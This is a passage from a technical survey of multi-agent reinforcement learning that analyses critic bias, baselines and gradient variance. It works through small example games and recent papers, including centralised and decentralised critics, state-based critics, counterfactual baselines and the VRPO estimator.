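The first term is an ordinary baseline, because the state s_t was there before the agent acted. The last sum is the dangerous part, because the agent's action influences which states come later. Write e(s) for the critic's error in state s, meaning its prediction minus the true value under everyone's current policies. With a critic that takes in the full state, the error in the expected gradient is then

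```
bias = E[ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) × Σ_{k≥1} γ^k λ^{k−1} (1−λ) e(s_{t+k}) ]
```

At λ = 1, every weight in the sum is zero, so the bias is zero however wrong V is. Their total grows quickly as λ falls. With γ = 0.99 and a long episode, it is 0.50 at λ = 0.99 and 0.83 at λ = 0.95, the value used in independent PPO's StarCraft tests.

Averaging leaves only the part of the critic's error that varies with the agent's own action. If the critic underestimates all later states equally and the action does not affect when the episode ends, the errors cancel, as a baseline does. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) uses the same fact for agents whose critics take only their neighbourhood as input. Apart from the effect of leaving out everything beyond that neighbourhood, the bias equals the critic's error weighted by the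 score, and any component that does not depend on agent i's action drops out.

Unfortunately, teammates' learning rarely changes all states equally. States where success depends on teamwork gain the most when teammates improve, so a stale critic underrates them in particular. Add a first step to the three-agent game, in which agent 1 alone decides whether the team plays or takes a sure reward of 0.3. When all three agents choose 1 half the time, playing is worth 0.125 and the sure reward is better. Once the teammates are at 0.9, playing is worth 0.405, and agent 1 should learn to play. Let its parameter be the probability of playing, currently 0.5, and ignore discounting. The true gradient is 0.405 − 0.3 = 0.105. With a critic that still values the game at 0.125, GAE gives on average

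```
λ × 0.405 + (1−λ) × 0.125 − 0.3  =  0.28 λ − 0.175
```

The expected gradient is 0.105 at λ = 1, which is correct, and −0.175 at λ = 0, where agent 1 learns to avoid the game. The sign changes at λ = 0.625. At λ = 0.95 the expected gradient is 0.091, which is nearly right, but only because the game immediately follows the decision. If the game starts k steps after the decision and the critic is equally stale at the steps in between, λ^k replaces λ in the formula. With λ = 0.95, the expected gradient is then negative for k ≥ 10.

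A controlled test with a single learner shows how sensitive training can be to λ. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. They used a variant of PPO that limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. Training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. When each token counts as a step, λ = 0.99 gives a reward that arrives 500 tokens later a weight below one per cent, so the learning signal comes almost entirely from the critic. Training at 0.99 recovered after they restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, and improved further when they fitted the critic to final outcomes instead of its own earlier estimates. Larger critic errors did more damage to training,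 which is consistent with the formula.

The formula does not imply that λ = 1 is always best. In the simulated control tasks that Schulman and colleagues ran, learning was usually fastest at intermediate values of λ, where a small bias was worth the reduction in noise. They found the bias too large only at λ = 0.

A critic can also reduce the noise from later steps without adding bias. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* uses a critic Q of action values and computes V(s) as the average of Q(s,a) over the policy that is acting. At λ = 1 its estimate works out as

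```
return − V(s_t) + Σ_{k≥1} γ^k [ V(s_{t+k}) − Q(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) ]
```

Each bracket compares the average action with the sampled one, so it averages zero over the choice made at that step, whatever the values of Q. A stale Q therefore adds only variance. A good Q removes noise that an exact V leaves in place, because V cannot account for which actions the players sample later. In card games and similar contests this noise never goes away, since good play there is partly random. The method lowered exploitability, a measure of how much players could gain by changing their strategies, by more than 15 per cent compared with tuned versions of algorithms including IPPO and MAPPO. But computing V requires every player's current policy, and a poor Q biases the estimate when λ is below 1.

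### Giving the critic every agent's action

Lowe and colleagues proposed a critic that takes every agent's action as input, which completely solves the problem in the one-step game. The reward for the joint action (1, 1, 1) is 1 whether the teammates choose 1 half the time or nine times in ten, so changes in their policies never make the critic inaccurate.

The version with a first step shows the limit of the idea. Only agent 1 acts in that step, so its choice is the whole joint action, and choosing to play always leads to the game. The transitions are therefore stationary, but the value of playing still rises from 0.125 to 0.405 because it depends on what the teammates do one step later. If the output of a critic fitted before the teammates improved replaces the return, agent 1's expected gradient is −0.175, even though the critic takes in the whole joint action. In general, the action value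 at step t depends on all the policies from step t+1 onward, and fixing the actions at step t does not remove that dependence.

Giving the critic the global state without the actions helps even less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that centralised training resolves non-stationarity because the critic has access to the full joint state. In the one-step game there is only one state, so any critic sees the full state, yet that state's value still more than triples when the teammates improve.

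Taking in all the actions does make the critic easier to update after teammates' policies change. The values of joint actions inside the game are still correct, so an algorithm can average them over the new policies, get 0.405, and correct the value of the first step without playing again. MADDPG computes its target this way. Lowe and colleagues note that this requires the other agents' policies. When these are unavailable, they let each agent learn a model of every other agent from that agent's observed actions, and errors in these models also enter the target.

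*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) explains that when policies change, the value function becomes partly obsolete and biased towards the returns that the old policies produced. Bootstrapping from it passes the bias on to new estimates. The errors can compound, and whether they make learning unstable depends on the learning rate and on how drastically the policies change. This applies to both centralised and decentralised critics, since both estimate returns under the current policies. It is also the best argument for small policy steps.

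Lyu and colleagues nevertheless expect centralised critics to cope better, because their targets are steadier. In the three-agent game with the teammates at 0.9, a decentralised critic that evaluates agent 1's choice of 1 receives a target of 1 in 81 per cent of plays and 0 in the rest, so it needs many plays to distinguish a change in the teammates from an unlucky run. A centralised critic receives 1 every time all three choose 1. Lyu and colleagues write that centralised targets have no variance, which is true of this game but not in general, since chance events and later actions still vary in longer games. They expect the advantage to hold only for a moderate number of agents. In most of their tests, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well.

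In the longer 2024 version, Lyu and colleagues separate a learned critic's approximation bias, which would exist even if all policies stayed fixed, from the lag behind changing policies that bootstrapping adds. Full information about the actions does not remove approximation bias. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) compared the values predicted by MADDPG's critic with the discounted rewards that followed, to check for the overestimation known from single-agent methods. Overestimation arises because a policy trained to maximise the critic's output shifts towards actions that the critic overrates, so the error directly affects the policy update.

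### When a baseline does add bias

The proof that a baseline adds no bias assumes that the baseline does not depend on the agent's current action. Two common practices break this condition or change the formula it applies to.

Fitting the critic to a batch of plays and then using it as the baseline for the same batch biases the gradient, because the baseline then contains the returns it is meant to correct, and those depend on the actions. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the batch so closely that every prediction error is zero and the gradient estimate vanishes. They avoid this bias by computing the advantages with the previous round's critic and refitting it only after the policy update. Part of the critic's staleness in multi-agent training is therefore deliberate.

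A batch average shows how large the effect is. If the baseline is the mean reward of G plays, including the play it corrects, then

```
R_i − mean of all G  =  (G−1)/G × (R_i − mean of the other G−1)
```

The other plays are independent of play i, so the right-hand bracket is unbiased. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the only difference is this constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. With eight plays of the three-agent game, agent 1's expected gradient would be 0.71 instead of 0.81.

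The factor is harmless only if it is the same for every state. A flexible critic can memorise states that occur once in a batch, which cancels their contribution to the gradient, while frequently visited states keep nearly all of theirs. This uneven scaling changes the direction of the update. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the size of the bias depends on details such as early stopping and network size, which makes it hard to analyse. In its rerun of one published method, an elaborate action-dependent baseline performed about as well as a plain state baseline when both were fitted only after the policy step.

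When teammates share a reward, agent 2's record of a play contains the same reward as agent 1's, so it is not an independent sample. If agent 1's baseline averages its teammates' records of the same play, the baseline equals the reward and the gradient estimate is zero. To avoid this, the average has to leave out every agent's record of that play.

PPO is the second exception. In its first gradient step on a batch, the ratio of new to old probabilities is 1 and PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient, so the proof applies. In later steps, clipping makes the update depend on the sign of the advantage, which depends partly on the baseline. Suppose the plays were recorded with agent 1 at 0.5 and its teammates at 0.9, and earlier steps have already moved agent 1 to 0.62, past the limit of 0.6 for ε = 0.2. With any baseline b between 0 and 1, clipping removes the gradient from every successful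 play and every play in which agent 1 chose 0. Only plays in which agent 1 chose 1 and a teammate caused the failure still contribute. They make up 9.5 per cent of plays, and the expected gradient is −0.19b, which is −0.08 with the fresh baseline, −0.02 with the stale one and 0 without a baseline. The effect is small and pulls the policy back towards the limit, but the baseline changes the average update, which it cannot do in the unclipped formula.

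Reusing data also introduces a bias that does not come from the critic. Suppose all three agents start at 0.5, play one batch and update on it several times, so that the teammates reach 0.6. Agent 1's true gradient is now 0.36, but the batch was recorded with teammates at 0.5, so the estimate still averages 0.25, with any baseline or none. The reweighting in HAPPO corrects this error for agents that update in turn.

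Many PPO implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues argue against this because advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its optimum, so that the updates fade out, whereas dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. When they removed normalisation, their model's results on held-out problems improved. In the three-agent game with an exact baseline, normalisation multiplies the advantages by 3 when all agents are at 0.5 and by 6 when they are all at 0.99. In a team, oversized late updates would also keep changing the returns that the other agents' critics have to predict.

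### Measured critic error

Theoretical work often assumes these errors are absent, so it gives little idea of how large they are. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026), for example, studies agents that work with teammates they do not control. It proves its two estimators unbiased and derives their variance for unbiased value functions, but leaves learned critics to later work. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes the critic's error for a single agent. Even in this setting, its bounds contain drift terms for the policy's movement when it tracks the error through the critic's loss. It also assumes separately that a small critic loss means accurate advantages.

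*TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, provides the most direct recent multi-agent measurement of critic error. It compares the critic's predictions with the average return over many fresh plays of the current policies, so the measured error includes any caused by the critic lagging behind policy changes. Centralised critics had substantially lower error in scenarios where the outcome depends on information that individual agents lack, and little or no advantage where local observations were enough. Error and episode return had a correlation of −0.82, which is consistent with inaccurate critics reducing team performance. The causal direction is uncertain, however, since the returns of a team that wins reliably are also easier to predict. The dependence on the scenario suggests that missing information caused much of the gap. If lag behind changing teammates were the main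 cause, centralised critics should have had an advantage in the other scenarios as well.

Explained variance is a simpler measure of a critic's quality. It is the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a critic no better than a constant. It can mislead when the targets are bootstrapped, because they partly consist of the critic's own earlier predictions. In the language-model experiments by Qi and colleagues, explained variance against bootstrapped targets rose almost to 1 while training was still unstable. It became informative once they measured it against the rewards that followed.

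The measurement in *TABX* does not separate the error that learning teammates cause from the error a critic would have anyway, which can be large. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes how, in single-agent PPO, a critic that fitted one batch well has a high error on the same batch after later updates. *EVPO* (2026) trained a language model with PPO on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For roughly the first 150 training steps, the critic predicted returns less accurately than a constant. Gradients were unusually large in that period, and the success rate was low and unstable. Replacing the critic's output with the batch's average return early in training, or training the critic before the policy, made learning faster and steadier.

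## How much a baseline should know about the other agents

In the *TABX* battles, centralised critics predicted returns more accurately than decentralised ones when agents lacked important information, so we might expect them to give a less noisy gradient too. To test this separately, suppose that every policy stays fixed and every critic is exact. Then no critic is stale, and all the error in the gradient comes from sampling.

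### Equal on average, noisier with more information

Lyu and colleagues (2021) compare two algorithms that replace the return with a critic's output. One gives each agent a decentralised critic Q_i(h_i, a_i), where h_i is the agent's own history of observations and actions. The other uses a centralised critic Q(h, a), which takes every agent's history and action as input.

Their first theorem is that both algorithms have the same expected gradient. An exact decentralised critic equals the centralised one averaged over everything the teammates may have observed and done, given what agent i knows. Agent i's score doesn't depend on the teammates' choices, so the expected gradient is the same whether the critic averages over those choices beforehand or the algorithm averages over many plays.

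This result undercuts a common argument for centralised critics, that they help agents learn to cooperate. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the result with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C once and both receive the reward shown below.

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

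If agent 2 chooses at random, action A is worth an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 to agent 1, and C is worth 3.7. A centralised critic soon learns that the agents earn 11 when both choose A, but agent 1's update still uses the values −30 and 0 whenever agent 2 chooses B or C, and these outweigh the 11. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on both choosing C, which earns 5. A single controller choosing both actions always found the pair that earns 11. A better baseline would not have helped the agents, since no baseline changes the expected gradient.

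The second theorem states that, with exact critics, the gradient's variance is at least as high with the centralised critic as with the decentralised one. Lyu and colleagues' example is the Morning Game, where one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses at random, the decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5. The centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so its value for the same action has a variance of 2.25. In 200 trials, the measured variance per play was zero with decentralised critics and positive with centralised ones.

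Teammates' observations add noise in the same way. Suppose each agent earns r if its action matches a random bit that only the other agent observes, and −r if it does not. The agent cannot do better than chance, so a decentralised critic values both actions at 0. A centralised critic also receives the other agent's bit, so it outputs r or −r, with variance r². These values are correct, but the agent cannot use them to choose a better action because it does not observe the bit.

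In the three-agent game, with every agent choosing 1 half the time, the exact critics give agent 1 these gradient estimates:

| Critic in place of the reward | Baseline | Possible estimates | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centralised Q | None | 2, 0 | 0.4375 |
| Centralised Q | Value, 1/8 | 1.75, 0.25, −0.25 | 0.375 |
| Centralised Q | Counterfactual | 1, 0 | 0.1875 |
| Decentralised Q | None | 0.5, 0 | 0.0625 |
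| Decentralised Q | Value, 1/8 | 0.25 | 0 |

The decentralised critic assigns a value of 0.25 to choosing 1 and 0 to choosing 0. Subtracting the value baseline gives +0.125 and −0.125, and multiplying these by the scores of +2 and −2 gives 0.25 in both cases, so every play yields the true gradient. No counterfactual comparison of the sampled rewards can match this, because agent 1's estimate still depends on whether its teammates happened to choose 1.

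However, either the critic or the policy update has to average over the teammates' actions. To estimate the 0.25 with a standard error of a tenth of that value, a decentralised critic needs about 300 plays in which agent 1 chooses 1, and the teammates' policies must not change during those plays. A centralised critic needs to see each of the eight joint actions only once. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias in the critic and variance in the policy update.

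The zero variance also requires the critic to replace the reward, and in that role the critic's errors bias the gradient. If agent 1 keeps the sampled reward and uses a critic only as a baseline, the ranking in this game reverses, because the counterfactual baseline conditions on the teammates' actions and leaves half as much variance as the value baseline. The benefit of extra information therefore depends on how the critic is used, and a theorem about critics that replace the return doesn't determine what a baseline should condition on.

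### Tests with learned critics

Lyu and colleagues then compared the two algorithms with learned critics, using 20 runs per method in most tasks. The algorithms performed similarly in most tests, but when they differed, the decentralised critics usually did better.

The clearest case is Dec-Tiger, a standard test of coordination. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen. Listening slightly reduces the team's reward but indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. The team earns 20 if both open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's, and loses 100 if they open different doors. Agents with the centralised critic stopped listening and learned to open an agreed door on the first step, which loses 15 on average. Lyu and colleagues argue that noisy updates kept changing the policies,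 so the agents rarely opened the same door after listening, and opening an agreed door without listening seemed safer and better.

In Cleaner, a maze where agents earn rewards for visiting new squares, the best plan is to split up and take different paths. With the centralised critic, both agents took the longer path. In three navigation tasks, agents trained with decentralised critics reliably reached the best result, while agents trained with centralised critics struggled to reach it in some runs.

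In Capture Target, two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment. As the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12, the centralised version fell further behind the decentralised one. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the larger range of observations, which makes the teammate's history a bigger source of noise. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate gradient noise, because a larger grid also gives the centralised critic, which takes in both agents' histories, a harder function to learn. Lyu and colleagues measured gradient noise directly only in the Morning Game.

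### Critics that take in only the state

Both algorithms above use critics that take histories as input. Many practical systems, including COMA, use the state instead, because simulators provide it and it is usually shorter than a history. *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) shows that this substitution can bias the gradient even if the critic has learned the state's value exactly.

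The paper's example is again Dec-Tiger, this time with three steps. Suppose both agents have listened once and both heard the tiger on the right, so it is there with a probability of about 97 per cent. By the paper's calculation, listening again then has a value of about 13.9. A critic whose only input is the tiger's position gives the same action a value of about −16.2, because it averages over all the histories possible with the tiger there, including those in which the agents have heard nothing or conflicting sounds.

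This error discourages agents from gathering information. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing which side of a hidden coin is up, and can look at the coin first for a penalty of 0.1. It looks half the time, and it guesses correctly every time after looking and half the time otherwise. Its expected return is 0.9 if it looks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the gradient with respect to the probability of looking is 0.4. A critic whose only input is the coin gives a value of 0.75 before the guess, whether or not the agent has looked. If this value replaces the rest of the return, the estimated return is 0.65 for looking and 0.75 for not looking. The expected gradient is then −0.1, so the agent learns not to look.

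If the same critic is only a baseline for complete returns, the bias disappears and the expected gradient in the coin example is 0.4. However, Lyu and colleagues note that a state value may be a poor baseline for reducing variance. With generalised advantage estimation, the expected gradient is 0.5λ − 0.1, or 0.375 at λ = 0.95. A policy trained this way would learn to look, but in tasks where the benefit arrives many steps later, more of the signal would come from the critic.

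The bias disappears when each agent acts only on its latest observation and the state fully determines that observation. This roughly describes StarCraft, where each unit observes what is within its range and distant units rarely affect its decisions. Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with a state critic, a history critic and a critic that uses both on five StarCraft maps, and the state critic performed best on most of them. They suggest that a history contains outdated information that the critic must learn to ignore. In Dec-Tiger, where agents need to gather information, the history critic clearly beat the state critic.

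The combined critic did best in Dec-Tiger, a box-pushing task and Cleaner, even though it reused settings tuned for the history critic. In theory, it is unbiased but has higher variance than the history critic. The three options therefore don't consistently improve as the critic gets more information. In the longer journal version, Lyu and colleagues recommend the combined critic, advise against state-only critics where agents must actively gather information, and suggest decentralised critics by default where centralised training is difficult. They found no significant performance gaps on most tasks, so the choice of critic matters mainly in tasks with the features described above.

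### How the noise grows with the team

Lyu and colleagues' second theorem gives the direction of the difference in variance but not its size. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* bounds its size for agents that observe the full state. Let B_i be the largest possible length of agent i's score, and ε_j the largest counterfactual advantage, positive or negative, that agent j can have. With exact critics and no baseline,

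```
Var(centralised) − Var(decentralised)  ≤  B_i² / (1 − γ²) × Σ_{j≠i} ε_j²
```

The sum has one term for each teammate, so if the largest ε stays the same as the team grows, the bound grows in proportion to N − 1. With the counterfactual baseline it becomes

```
Var(counterfactual) − Var(decentralised)  ≤  B_i² ε_i² / (1 − γ²)
```

and the number of agents drops out.

To prove the first bound, the paper compares two estimates that multiply the same score by Q and by Q_i. Since both have the same mean, their variances differ by the average of the squared score times (Q − Q_i)². Here Q − Q_i is how far the teammates' actual choices move the team's expected return from its average. The paper then shows that the variance of the teammates' combined effect is at most the sum of the variances of their separate counterfactual advantages.

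A game in which the agents' contributions simply add up reaches the bound exactly. Suppose each of N agents chooses 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the team earns one point for every 1. Each counterfactual advantage is ±1/2, and the score is ±2. There are no later steps, so γ plays no role, and the bound is 4 × (N − 1) × 1/4 = N − 1. The actual difference is also N − 1. For ten agents, the baselines have the following effects on one agent's gradient estimate, whose mean is 1:

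| Baseline subtracted from the team's reward | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 109 |
| Value, 5 | 9 |
| Counterfactual | 0 |

Here the ordinary value baseline removes most of the noise, because the reward is always positive and its average is large. The remaining variance of 9 comes entirely from the nine teammates, and it would be 99 in a team of 100. The counterfactual baseline is the teammates' total plus 1/2. Subtracting it from the reward leaves +1/2 or −1/2, and the estimate is always exactly 1.

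In the three-agent game, where the agents' effects depend on one another, the bounds are loose. Without a baseline, the centralised estimate has 0.375 more variance than the decentralised one, against a bound of 2. With the counterfactual baseline, the difference is 0.125, against a bound of 1. For ten agents under the same rule, the difference without a baseline is about 0.004 while the bound rises to 9, so the "at most linear" growth in extra variance is a worst case.

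Both bounds also compare against a decentralised critic without a baseline, which can be very noisy. In the additive game with ten agents, that estimate has a variance of 100. According to the paper, ε_i may be large when one agent's action can undo its teammates' mistakes. The counterfactual baseline then still leaves a lot of noise from the agent's own exploration, which is the paper's motivation for deriving an optimal baseline.

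Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a compromise for teams whose total reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. Each agent's critic estimates that agent's own future reward and takes input only from the agents that can affect that reward. The method finds these agents by tracing influence backwards from each reward, using known facts about who influences whose state, who observes whom and who affects whose reward.

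Syed and Bai use the example of a building where heat passes through shared walls. A room's temperature one step ahead depends on its neighbours, two steps ahead on its neighbours' neighbours as well, and so on. They prove that the action value depends only on the agents found by tracing influence in this way, and that the resulting gradient has a lower total variance than one from a fully centralised critic. If influence spreads quickly, this set can grow to include nearly every agent. For large teams where this happens, they stop the tracing early, which makes the critic approximate, and report faster convergence than with the exact set. The method requires knowing in advance which agents influence each other, and this is easier to work out for a building than for a battle.

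### Teammates whose behaviour the baseline can recognise

The counterfactual baseline uses teammates' actions at the current step. A baseline can also use their past behavior, which may indicate what kind of teammates they are. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* studies this for teams in which the learning algorithm controls only some of the agents. The other agents vary from episode to episode, but their policies are fixed, so they cannot make a critic stale by learning. The paper compares a baseline that uses only the controlled agents' histories with a joint baseline that also uses the uncontrolled agents' histories.

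Both baselines leave the expected advantage unchanged, because the controlled agents choose their actions without access to the others' histories. To compare the variances, fix the controlled agents' action and their histories, and let only the others' histories vary. Write σ_Q and σ_V for the standard deviations of the action's value and of the joint baseline, and ρ for their correlation. If both methods use the same estimate of the return, the joint baseline changes the variance by

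```
Var[Q] − Var[Q − V] = 2 ρ σ_Q σ_V − σ_V²
```

Subtracting the joint baseline V from the action value Q reduces variance exactly when ρ > σ_V/(2σ_Q), where ρ is the correlation between V and Q, and σ_V and σ_Q are their standard deviations. The baseline therefore has to rise and fall with Q without varying too much itself. Even with perfect correlation, it adds noise if its standard deviation is more than twice that of Q.

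In the paper's example, two controlled and four uncontrolled agents earn a reward of 1 if all six choose the same number. The uncontrolled agents are equally likely to be a "mostly 0" team, in which each chooses 0 with probability 0.9, or a "mostly 1" team, in which each chooses 1 with probability 0.75. The controlled pair chooses 0 together with probability 0.8 and 1 together otherwise. Without information about the team type, the baseline is about 0.30 per step. With it, the baseline is 0.52 for the "mostly 0" team and 0.07 for the "mostly 1" team. When the pair chooses 0, the baseline that uses the team type reduces the variance of the estimated advantage from 0.221 to 0.124.

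If the pair instead chooses 0 together only 20 per cent of the time, the "mostly 0" team becomes the worse partner on average but is still the better partner for choosing 0. The correlation is −1, and the joint baseline increases the variance for that action. The paper gives the new figure as 0.281, but its formula gives about 0.265.

The paper conjectures that the reductions usually outweigh the increases, because the policy takes the favourable actions more often. This must hold with an exact critic and the same estimate of the return, because Q averaged over the policy's actions is V. The average of 2 Cov[Q, V] − Var[V] is therefore 2 Var[V] − Var[V] = Var[V], which is never negative.

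But the gradient also multiplies each advantage by the score, which is larger for rare actions. In the favourable example, the joint baseline helps when the pair chooses 0 but hurts when it makes the rarer choice of 1. If one logit controls the pair's choice, replacing the ordinary baseline with the joint one raises the variance of the gradient for a single step from 0.026 to 0.039, even in this example.

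Knowing about the other agents helps most when their behaviour has lasting effects on the rewards, so the benefit appears in longer episodes. Suppose ten steps remain and the algorithm uses complete returns. The uncontrolled team's type then affects all ten rewards, and the ordinary baseline cannot account for any of that difference. The variance of the gradient for the first step is 0.89 with the ordinary baseline and 0.26 with the joint one.

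The experiments favour the joint critic. In the coordination game, two existing training algorithms learned faster with it. In a stag hunt, where agents need help to catch the valuable prey, one of the algorithms did better with the joint critic alongside all four types of unfamiliar teammate, and the difference was statistically significant for three. In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, the joint critic significantly improved one algorithm's results with all five types of teammate but made no significant difference to the other's. Because these tests used the critics for bootstrapping as well as for the baseline, the gains may come partly from more accurate estimates of later values.

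### Noise that remains with an exact value function

Even an exact V leaves noise in the gradient estimate from the actions that players sample later. In games with hidden information, this noise does not fade with training, because players must keep randomizing their actions to avoid being predictable and exploited. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* aims to remove this noise.

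The paper illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 2 chooses heads half the time, both of player 1's actions are worth 0, and so is the state after either action. An exact V is therefore 0 everywhere. With λ = 1, GAE still gives player 1's action an advantage of +1 or −1, depending on player 2's coin, although the true advantage is 0. This estimate has a variance of 1, and improving V cannot reduce it.

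In longer games the same thing happens at every later move. The paper treats chance events, such as card deals, as moves by an extra player with a fixed policy. With an exact V, each one-step error δ is then exactly the advantage of the action sampled at that step, so

```
GAE_t = A_t + (γλ) A_{t+1} + (γλ)² A_{t+2} + ...
```

Only A_t concerns the action the agent is learning about. Each later term averages to zero, so the estimate stays correct on average, but the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up.

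The estimator that computes V(s) by averaging Q(s, a) over the acting player's policy removes them. The paper calls it Q-boosting. For any λ, it replaces the usual one-step error with

```
δ⁺_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)

boost_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) + δ⁺_t + (γλ) δ⁺_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ⁺_{t+2} + ...
```

GAE compares what follows an action with the average value of the state, while δ⁺ compares it with the value of the action the player took. If Q is exact, every δ⁺ is zero and the estimate is the true advantage. In matching pennies, player 2's coin determines the reward, but Q already includes that result, so δ⁺ is zero and player 1's estimated advantage is 0.

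An inexact Q replaces the sampling noise with critic error. The paper proves that when later actions differ in value, a sufficiently accurate Q gives a lower mean squared error than GAE with a perfect V. In matching pennies, Q is accurate enough if every predicted action value is within 1/4 of the truth, a generous margin for rewards of ±1. The guaranteed margin can be much smaller in a long game because errors at many steps can add up.

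The paper tested the estimator in VRPO, an algorithm that otherwise works much like PPO. The games were the bluffing game Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. All three are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The reduction of more than 15 per cent mentioned earlier came from runs with shared settings, and the gap depends on how strongly training pushes the policies towards randomness. The table compares VRPO with the best alternative in each game, first at λ = 0.95 with the shared settings, and then in separate runs where the strength of that push is set to whatever works best for each algorithm.

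| Game | Shared settings: VRPO / best alternative | Best strength for each: VRPO / best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-move Hex | 0.079 / 0.124 | 0.086 / 0.095 |
| Hidden-move noughts and crosses | 0.090 / 0.117 | 0.089 / 0.103 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.092 / 0.111 | 0.099 / 0.102 |

On the right, the reductions are 9, 14 and 3 per cent, and the last is within the variation between runs. VRPO still leads in every game, but the headline figure is partly due to settings that favoured it. With the weakest push the paper tested, VRPO was much more exploitable than MAPPO in all three games.

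Another result supports the diagnosis itself. MAPPO, whose critic receives the full state, did best in all three games at λ = 0, where GAE ignores all later sampled actions. In hidden-move Hex, its exploitability was 0.106 at λ = 0 and 0.125 at λ = 0.95. IPPO, whose critic receives only one player's information, did worst at λ = 0, with 0.180 against 0.138. Bootstrapping evidently helps when the critic is well informed, because it removes the later noise, but with a poorly informed critic the added bias outweighs that benefit.

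The estimator also scaled to much larger games. In Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game with teams of one and two, VRPO beat the previous best program, which had used MAPPO, after a similar amount of training. In two-player no-limit poker, it finished slightly ahead of a strong program over a million hands, winning 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Averaging over actions added only 4 to 9 per cent to the training time. Because this averaging requires a small set of actions at each step, the paper split each Dou Dizhu play into several smaller decisions, reducing the maximum number of options per decision from 27,472 to 35.

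## Whether the counterfactual baseline is the best one, and how it performs

The counterfactual baseline averages the values of an agent's actions, weighting each by the probability that the agent takes it. The proof that the baseline adds no bias doesn't depend on these weights, so any other weighted average of the same values would also leave the expected gradient unchanged, and some would make the gradient estimates less noisy.

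### The weighting with the least variance

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* derives the best weighting, assuming an exact critic and agents that observe the full state. The noise in agent i's gradient estimate comes from the state, from the teammates' sampled actions and from agent i's own sampled action. A baseline computed from the state and the teammates' actions can change only the part that comes from agent i's own action. So fix the state and the teammates' actions, and write w for the squared length of agent i's score. What remains is the single-agent problem that Greensmith and colleagues solved, and the answer has the same form:

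```
b* = E[wQ] / E[w]
```

The averages are over agent i's own actions. As in the single-agent case, using any other baseline b increases the variance by (b − b*)² E[w], so the variance is lower the closer b is to b*.

Calculating w exactly is expensive. The score has one component for every weight in the policy network, around 10,000 by the paper's estimate, and the formula needs it for every action. The paper's cheaper version measures the score only at the network's output layer, which has one logit per action. For a softmax policy this gives

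```
w(a) = 1 + Σ_c π(c)² − 2π(a)
```

which requires nothing but the action probabilities. Frequent actions have a small w, so the optimal baseline gives rare actions more weight than the counterfactual baseline does.

In the paper's example, an agent has three actions and its teammates' actions are fixed.

| Action | Probability | Value | w | Weight in the optimal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
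| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.46 | 0.43 |

The counterfactual baseline is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.7, and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. The paper gives a variance of 1321 without a baseline, 1015 with the counterfactual baseline and 673 with the optimal one. The 1015 should be 1020, because the calculation has 2.327 in place of 7.327.

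The gain comes from spreading the learning signal over more plays. With the counterfactual baseline, 90 per cent of the expected update to action 3's logit comes from the one play in ten in which the agent takes action 3. With the optimal baseline, the share is 57 per cent. Most of the rest comes from plays of action 1, whose value is 41.7 below the optimal baseline, compared with 9.7 below the counterfactual one.

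### When the counterfactual baseline is noisier than none

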